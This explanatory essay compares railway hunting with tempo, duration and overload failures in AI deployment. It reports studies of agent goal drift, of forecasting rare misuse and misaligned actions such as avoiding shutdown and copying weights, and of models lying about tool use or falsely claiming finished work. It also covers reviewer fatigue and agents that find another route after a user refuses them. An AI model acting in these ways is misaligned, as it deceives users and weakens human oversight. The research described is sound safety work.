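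In these failures, the agent acts too late. They depend on tempo, but they are not hunting, because no oscillation feeds on itself. A test at the normal pace of the task would also reveal them, but many benchmarks stop the clock while the model thinks. In *ARE* (2025), GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0 per cent on a set of time-sensitive tasks when its thinking time counted and 34.4 per cent when every action took a fixed one second. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which two models work together to defuse a bomb, lets the clock run by default but also has a mode that pauses it. Pan and colleagues compared 14 other benchmarks and found only one that varied the pace of its tasks, and it did so only partly.

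Faults caused by server load or by loops between agents should also disappear at a slow enough pace. Other failures get worse as the pace drops. Suppose an agent's login expires after an hour and its task takes 600 actions. At ten actions a minute the agent finishes just in time, but at five a minute the login expires halfway through. This failure depends on how many hours the task runs, while others depend on how many steps it takes. Replaying the task at half pace doubles the hours but leaves the steps unchanged, so testers need to record both.

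### An agent that drifts from its task

An agent on a long task can gradually move away from the goal it was given. This looks rather like hunting, because each action affects the next and a small departure can grow.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told each agent to maximise profit, then sent it messages urging it to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as

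**0.5 − 0.5(S − M)/T**

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and *T* the total budget. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into the first kind of stock and 20 per cent into the second has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 steps, the older model GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

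Menon and colleagues did not vary the pace, but the drift would remain at half the pace, because a language model chooses its next action from the text in its context. If the operator waits twice as long between steps, that text is the same at step 31, and so are the chances of each possible answer. This rules out tempo as the cause. Restarting with only the original instructions would probably remove the drift, since the same newer models did not drift from a clean start. The failure therefore depends on duration, measured in steps. Pace could matter if the agent traded in a real market, where prices would change while it chose its next action.

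The length of the history also mattered in a harder version, in which the agent first had to reduce emissions and then switch to profit. The newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch. Two models consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps when the first phase had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32.

The number of steps that depend on one another seems to matter more to the failure of long runs than the amount of text the model has to read. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested this on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, with histories that were left alone, shortened or padded. When the history was left alone, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at 2 steps would succeed about 60 per cent of the time at 32. Padding the history made no significant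 difference to the decline, and shortening it made the decline steeper.

This makes a restart test harder to interpret, because a restart can remove information that the agent still needs. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the agent's code environment partway through long data-analysis tasks and compared its later answers with those from the same part of an uninterrupted run. It grouped the tasks by how well the uninterrupted run had gone, since a reset can discard good work as well as bad. The restart must also restore the original goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes a type of drift in which the goal is no longer in the text the model receives, and errors build up even if that text is always short.

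A failure can also seem to depend on duration when volume would explain it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had an automated attacker try to provoke unsafe behaviour in agents, first with a limit of four turns and then with a limit of ten. In the category "Long-Horizon Instability", the share of unsafe outcomes rose from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent. But ten turns give the attacker more attempts. If each turn had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 62.9 per cent after four turns would become 92 per cent after ten. The observed rate is lower, so the extra attempts could account for the rise without any build-up within the conversation. The calculation is rough, because the attacker adapts and some conversations end early. A better test would compare long conversations with several fresh, short ones that have the same total number of turns.

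### Why a rare failure is not like hunting

Suppose that a failure has a chance of one in a million on every query, whatever came before. The chance of seeing it at least once in *N* queries is

**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

where *p* is the chance per query. The expected number of failures is *Np*.

| Queries | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
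| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | Practically certain | 1,000 |

A developer who runs 10,000 test queries will probably see no failures, then have about 1,000 in the first billion queries after release. This looks like a train that passes a slow test and hunts in service, but the example wheelset would never hunt at low speed however long it ran, while more slow testing does find the AI system's failure. Three million queries have a 95 per cent chance of catching it whether they run at one per second, which takes 35 days, or at a thousand per second, which takes 50 minutes.

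The two kinds of failure can also combine. Between its two critical speeds, a railway vehicle hunts only if it meets a large enough bump. A failure in an AI system could likewise require a rare input to start it and a fast loop to sustain it. Slow testing would never reveal such a failure, and a short test at full speed would probably miss it.

The half-pace test is also less informative when failures are rare. If a failure occurred three times in three million queries at full pace, a replay of three million queries at half pace would have a 5 per cent chance of producing none even if pace made no difference. If it occurred once in a million queries, a replay of a million would have a 37 per cent chance of producing none. Repeating the failed query many times at each pace is more efficient, because some queries are much more likely than others to cause a failure.

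### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those differences between queries to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one later. In the paper, a query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 answers to a query contain dangerous instructions, its elicitation probability for that behaviour is about 0.3 per cent.

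In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries will probably not include the worst query in 100,000, but it does show how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability *p* into a score:

**ψ = −log(−log p)**

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line when the score is high. If ψₙ is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then

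**log(1/n) = aψₙ + b, which gives ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.**

(The paper prints the last step with log *n* − *b*, apparently a sign error.) The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger *n*. Reversing the first formula turns the score back into a probability:

**pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))**

An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, or 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1 per cent, or 10⁻³. The tenfold increase in *n* has reduced the size of the exponent from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase reduces it by the same factor:

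| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

The worst query in 100,000 would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, although the worst query in the test did so only about once in 1,000.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two groups of behaviours. The first was misuse, which meant giving instructions or technical details about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. A model assigns a probability to each successive token, so researchers can calculate a very small probability without waiting for the text to appear.

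The second group was misaligned actions: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own weights or other important information to an outside location. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions with one misaligned and one acceptable answer. They used 100,000 different system prompts, which are the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job.

They made three kinds of forecast: the highest elicitation probability in a deployment, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

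| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for a decision about a dangerous capability. The forecasts were more accurate with larger tests. Of those that used 900 queries to predict the highest misuse probability among 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell-curve method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

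The error of 0.06 for misaligned actions is misleadingly low because, on some questions, a system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one, leaving little to forecast. On the other questions, the average error was 0.19. The answers were also multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

Calculating the chance of one fixed sentence misses other ways of giving the same information, so in a smaller experiment the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and it correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50 per cent in three cases out of four.

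The method extrapolates up to three orders of magnitude beyond the number of test queries, for example from 100 to roughly 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect it to work for deployments of billions of queries too, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

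Only the number of queries varies in these experiments. The model answers each query separately, and no answer is used as input to another query. Just as Klingel's formula leaves out speed, the formula for ψₙ leaves out time. It gives the same forecast for a million queries whether they arrive in an hour or a year.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has tested a method that uses real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking,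 counts the known kinds to produce the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are five of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

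| Behaviour | Rate for previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, as forecast. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

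OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least that factor, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. For the types of content where a comparison was possible, they were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual test with difficult prompts.

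The method did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the method was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was more useful in the 11 categories where behaviour changed substantially, and was closer in 8 of them. The team revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so the forecasts were not entirely made before release.

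Researchers outside the company cannot use its private conversations, so the team repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the collection offers little evidence about long runs.

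OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that replaying a million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, even though that failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

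Replaying conversations does not vary tempo either. The new model normally writes one reply, which goes to a grader instead of a user, so the reply cannot affect what happens next. The team simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. The method captures some effects of duration because the new model receives the earlier part of the conversation, but an older model wrote that part.

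A version for coding agents restores some of the feedback by letting the agent act on the results of its own commands. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff and had a second model imitate the files, programs and websites that the agent would have used. Another model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones. The simulation can also reproduce a service failure from the original run. But the team did not vary the agents' speed or how many worked at once, so the experiment cannot show whether a faster pace would cause more failures.

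## Overload of servers and human reviewers

A deployed AI system depends on the servers that run its model, and often on people who check an agent's actions. Both can receive requests faster than they can handle them. In the simplest case, the backlog grows. In a worse case, the delays create extra work, and the overload continues after the surge that caused it has passed, much as hunting continues on smooth track.

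### A reviewer with a queue

Suppose that an agent needs a person's approval for some of its actions. Requests arrive at random, λ an hour on average, and one reviewer checks them in order, at an average rate of μ an hour. If the checking times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), the average time from a request to its decision is

**W = 1 / (μ − λ)**

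A reviewer who can check 20 actions an hour spends 3 minutes on each. The rest of *W* is waiting:

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 10 to 19 requests an hour nearly doubles the work but makes the wait for a decision ten times as long. Random arrivals come in clusters, and a reviewer who is busy 95 per cent of the time has little spare time to clear one cluster before the next. At 20 or more an hour, the reviewer never catches up. At 25, the backlog grows by about 5 an hour and reaches 40 by the end of an eight-hour day.

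This failure depends on tempo. At 24 requests an hour the backlog grows without limit, but at half that rate each decision takes 7.5 minutes, regardless of the total number of requests. Unlike hunting, the failure involves no oscillation. It also involves no feedback, because the backlog does not make more requests arrive, and the threshold is the same whether the load is rising or falling. If arrivals drop from 25 to 15 an hour, the backlog of 40 shrinks by 5 requests an hour and clears in about eight hours.

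The threshold is also easy to predict from slow tests. An operator can time the reviewer on a few dozen actions, count the requests that one agent makes in an hour, and multiply by the number of agents. That calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful when they are busy, which is unlikely.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes failures in which a temporary shock overloads a system and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the shock has gone. These metastable failures are rare and severe, and much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

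A program that gets no reply in time usually sends its request again. This is sensible if the first message got lost, but if the server was just slow, the retry adds to its load.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second. The programs that use it wait 2 seconds for a reply, then count the request as failed and retry it once. The server still processes requests whose senders have stopped waiting. At 700 new requests a second, with a short queue, every reply is on time, so there are no retries.

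If a brief surge leaves 3,000 requests in the queue, a new request waits 3 seconds and its reply comes too late. The queue shrinks by 300 requests a second at first, but after 2 seconds retries start to arrive and double the load to 1,400 a second. From then on the queue grows by 400 a second, and every reply is late even though the surge is over and the server is working at full capacity.

| New requests per second | Load if every reply is late | After a large enough shock |
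|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | Recovers |
| 600 | 1,200 | Stays stuck |
| 900 | 1,800 | Stays stuck |
| 1,100 | 2,200 | Overloaded even without a shock |

At any load between 500 and 1,000, the server can therefore run well or stay stuck, depending on what happened before. A bogie behaves the same way between its nonlinear critical speed, which corresponds to the limit of 500, and its linear critical speed, which corresponds to the limit of 1,000. An operator whose server is stuck at 700 has to bring the load below 500, just as a driver has to slow well below the speed at which hunting began.

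The number of retries changes only the lower limit. With four retries instead of one, a stuck server receives five times the original load, so the lower limit falls from 500 to 200. The upper limit stays at 1,000, so an engineer who raised the load smoothly until replies became late would measure no difference between the two settings. Similarly, friction changed the nonlinear critical speed of True's bogie but hardly affected the linear one.

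The analogy is not exact. Hunting settles at a fixed size, while the queue in this example grows until the server runs out of memory or somebody steps in. The server's lower limit is also 50 per cent below its upper one, compared with 17 per cent for the example vehicle's critical speeds.

### How often it happens, and how sharp the edge is

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of incident reports, found 21 public cases that were, or plausibly were, metastable failures, and added one from inside Twitter. Metastable failures accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the cases, and in most cases engineers had to cut the load to recover. One outage at IBM lasted over three days.

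They also give a general rule for the lower limit. It equals the normal capacity divided by the product of two numbers: the most that retries and similar reactions can multiply the load, and the most that overload can shrink the capacity. In the example above, these numbers are 2 and 1, which gives a lower limit of 500.

To see how sharp the boundary is, Huang and colleagues ran a database on three servers. Its clients waited 3 seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds:

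| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | Stuck |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the stuck run, clients were soon sending about 20,000 requests a second, of which about 600 succeeded. The database would have recovered if the cut had been one second shorter or two percentage points smaller. A tester who tried only the 78 per cent cut would have concluded that the system was safe.

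Losing a cache, a fast store of recent answers, can also cause lasting overload, as retries can. Suppose a database can answer 300 queries a second and a cache handles 90 per cent of queries, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache suddenly empties at that load, all 3,000 queries reach the database, which answers too late for the results to go back into the cache. The cache therefore stays empty, which keeps the database overloaded.

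Operators know about this risk and mostly accept it. To be safe from every shock, the operator of the 1,000-request server would have to keep the load under 500 and leave half the machine idle. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that avoiding the vulnerable range is sometimes impossible and, when possible, wastes a lot of capacity.

Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known such problems. This criticism is fair, and it supports the comparison with railways because sustained failure after a passing shock is a general pattern that engineers in several fields found separately.

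### What later work adds

Later research has tried to predict the failure. In *Modeling Metastability*, Haeberlen (2025) sketches a simple model that can indicate whether a system has metastable states. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) describe a set of tools they use on services at AWS.

Their example is a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait 5 seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server stayed overloaded for the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

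A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every accepted request is late. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so accepted requests still get their answers in time. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, which might lower its score on an ordinary test.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace these failures to components that are each stable alone but destabilize one another. A client that retries will recover from a lost message, and a server that works through its queue in order will recover from a surge, but together they can keep each other from recovering. In their simulation, a server handles 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A small surge does no lasting harm, but a larger one makes the backlog grow without end. The operator can prevent this without reducing the load by making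 clients wait longer before each successive retry or by having the server handle new requests before retries.

They also report an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, rather than a queue growing. This is closer to hunting than anything else in this literature, and a correction that arrives too late can cause such swings.

Companies that serve AI models are also exposed to overload. Isaacs and colleagues include an outage at OpenAI among recent examples of metastable failure. In January 2026, uneven routing overloaded some of the servers for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. According to the incident report, *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), users saw more errors and worse service for about two hours in total. Nothing in the report suggests that the overload sustained itself.

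An overloaded server normally sends late replies and error messages, which are easy to notice. A change in the content of its answers would be more serious for safety testing, because evaluations measure that content.

### A routing fault that grew twentyfold

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models; the models themselves had not changed.

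The routing fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that could accept inputs of up to a million tokens, and some ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to them by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the division of requests among servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, 16 per cent of the model's requests went to the wrong servers.

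The routing was also "sticky": after one request was misrouted, later requests in the same conversation usually went to the same wrong server. One user could therefore have a bad session while another noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

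The other two faults began on 25 August, on servers that use Google's AI chips. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. Separately, a software update exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens, and the compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most probable one.

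The compiler fault was hard to find because it occurred only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model settings. It could also disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the three faults for weeks. McAllister gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change a benchmark score. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading the affected conversations unless users had reported them. The faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them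 to the load-balancing change.

Anthropic denies that load made its model worse: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) likewise reports that heavy demand caused none of the faults. The routing fault became twenty times as common because engineers changed how they divided the traffic. At half the pace, the same rules would probably have sent a similar share of requests to the wrong servers. The wrong setting would also have shown up at any pace, given enough requests.

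The compiler fault is different, because batch size usually depends on how many requests arrive at once. An evaluation at a quiet hour, or on a test server, could have missed the batch sizes that triggered the fault. But the postmortem mentions only "certain" batch sizes and does not say they were large. Such a fault could instead appear at low load and disappear at high load, so a test above the normal tempo could also miss it.

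For six weeks in March and April 2026, users similarly complained that Claude Code had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated product changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Load was not the cause, and the underlying model had again not changed. A decline that comes and goes may look like a problem of busy hours when it depends on which version each user received.

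### Answers that vary with batch size

Batch size can change a model's answers even when nothing is broken. A language model may answer the same prompt differently even when its settings should make it choose the same tokens every time. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. A common explanation had been that the chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Willison (2025) quotes the lab's objection that a typical run of a model usually contains no operation for which that order would matter.

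The connection is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits for each number, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A server combines requests into batches because this is much faster than running them one by one. The programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, may arrange their sums differently for a batch of 4 than for a batch of 64, which slightly changes the results. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer continues from there. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests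 at the same moment.

Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) summarises the lab's experiment, in which a thousand runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers. With kernels that do their sums in the same order for every batch size, all thousand answers were identical. The lab released code for such kernels. Morph, which sells a model for editing code, says that making answers fully repeatable reduces speed by about 34 per cent, which explains why companies do not use these kernels everywhere.

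Most of these differences are harmless rewordings. The important case for a safety evaluation is a model that refuses a harmful request in one batch and complies with it in another. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, looked for such changes by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions.

In Kadadekar's first results, from three small models, the automatic scores changed in 0.51 per cent of cases for safety prompts, against 0.14 per cent for ordinary test questions. He then read 63 of the changed cases himself and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently and the scoring program had misread it. Correcting for these errors lowered the rate for safety prompts to about 0.16 per cent.

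The apparent special weakness of safety behaviour disappeared in a larger comparison of 15 models. Safety and ordinary answers changed about equally often, and the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent across models. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the more dangerous changes from refusal to compliance by 159 to 81. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often its wording changed in general.

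To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on the same hardware. Of these, 22 changed with the standard software and none changed with kernels that do not depend on batch size. This is good evidence that the arithmetic caused those changes, though he had picked the cases because they were sensitive. He also tested whether it matters whose requests share a batch, and found no overall effect. But that experiment could not have detected an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and 28 of the 31 changes it produced were in the unsafe direction.

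A rate of 0.16 per cent is small, but it means that a single test of a borderline prompt is weak evidence of what the model will do in service. The effect does not show a critical load, because the differences do not compound and larger batches are not known to be worse than small ones. Kadadekar advises running safety tests with the batch settings that the live service will use. A developer who needs certainty can eliminate the effect by changing the kernels, whereas railway engineers cannot eliminate creep.

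### When the reviewer speeds up

The queue formula assumes that a reviewer checks 20 actions an hour, regardless of how many arrive. If 40 arrive each hour, it predicts a growing backlog. But a person can avoid the backlog by spending half as long on each action.

Coding agents can overload the people who approve their actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, describes users who would otherwise face hundreds of approval prompts per session. If a four-hour session produced 200 prompts, the user could spend at most 72 seconds on each without falling behind, or 18 seconds with four such sessions open at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who often has three or four sessions open, though he lets an automatic check approve most of their actions.

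By default, Claude Code used to ask before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026 the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 per cent of prompts.

That figure proves little on its own, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many commands if 97 per cent of them were safe. Anthropic ran a better test, using commands known to be dangerous. The website Hyrax reports that the testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught roughly 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

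Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, and a fair comparison also has to count the safe commands that each side blocks. Still, the decline within a session fits fatigue, though it does not show that tempo is responsible. The test measured duration, by counting how many prompts a person had already seen, and the same 50 prompts spread over two days might or might not have the same effect. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would present the same prompts at two different rates.

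Overwork is also only part of the problem. Fresh reviewers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so slowing the agents down would not have made them reliable. One reason is that the prompts are hard to judge. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. In the study of file incidents, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports the actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

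People do reject things they can understand and have time to read. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. A plan is a page of ordinary language, and users see one once per task.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to get on with the job rather than from trust. The study also reports that agents are built to look for another way to do a task after a refusal. One participant refused several requests, then saw the agent carry on by a different route.

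A refusal can therefore act like a retry. Suppose that agents make 12 new requests an hour, that the reviewer refuses half of all requests, and that each refusal leads to one more request. The reviewer then gets 24 requests an hour, more than the 20 they can check carefully. A reviewer who approved everything would get only 12. Strict reviewing therefore lengthens the queue, and the quickest way for the reviewer to shorten it is to approve more requests.

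*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's work as a whole, rather than simply becoming careless. This may be a better use of limited attention, but it requires someone to be watching, and people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

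The 2026 framework *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the general problem oversight saturation and points out that it can continue unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. Overload is therefore harder to detect in a reviewer than in a server, because people complain when a server is slow, but a reviewer who rushes still decides promptly and keeps the queue empty.

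### What load tests and staged releases catch

Software companies already test above the expected tempo. In a load test, engineers send a service at least as much traffic as they ever expect it to receive and watch for delays and errors. This is the closest equivalent in computing to a railway overspeed test, and it can find failures that make themselves worse.

Huang and colleagues describe an overload at Twitter from the inside. The service was several years old, and its engineers regularly stress-tested it. During one peak load test on a busy day, requests began to fail. The engineers reduced the load twice, until it was more than 20 per cent below its level shortly before the peak, but the queue was over 50 per cent longer than it had been then, and the share of successful requests was still falling. The long queue filled the server's memory, so the server spent more time clearing memory,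 which made the queue longer. This cycle stopped only after a restart.

A load test that smoothly increased the load on the 1,000-request server to 950 would not reveal this. The engineers would have to hold the load at, say, 700, add a short surge, and then watch whether the service recovers, as Polach and Kaiser did with the large kink in their simulated track. Isaacs and colleagues use the same pattern of normal load, surge and normal load.

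Real tests of this kind are slow and expensive, so nobody can try every combination of load, queue length and retry setting. The tools at AWS start with a mathematical model that takes seconds, then use simulations that take minutes and a dummy service that takes hours, and only then propose a test of the real system. The earlier stages are not exact. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher in the dummy service than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues add that operators find the models' results of little practical value until a test on the real system confirms them.

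The other common precaution is staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small group and checks for problems before releasing it more widely. Anthropic did this with auto mode, which lets Claude Code approve its own actions under automatic checks. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it in March as a preview for customers on one plan. All users could choose it by July, and in August it became the default on most plans, though Enterprise customers still had to switch it on.

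Each stage resembles one of the 5 mph steps in Leary's tests, except that adding users raises the volume, the variety of tasks and the load on shared servers all at once. An early stage can reveal common faults, and faults that arise within one person's session, because each user already works at full pace. It provides little evidence of how the servers will perform when they later carry a hundred times the traffic. A small stage can also miss a fault that affects few requests. The routing fault of August 2025 affected 0.8 per cent of requests for more than three weeks before the change to load balancing made it obvious.

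Load tests can also miss wrong answers, because they usually measure how fast answers arrive and how many requests fail. Anthropic's servers, for example, were returning wrong tokens on time. The company has since begun running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, so that the tests go through the same routing and batching as users' requests.

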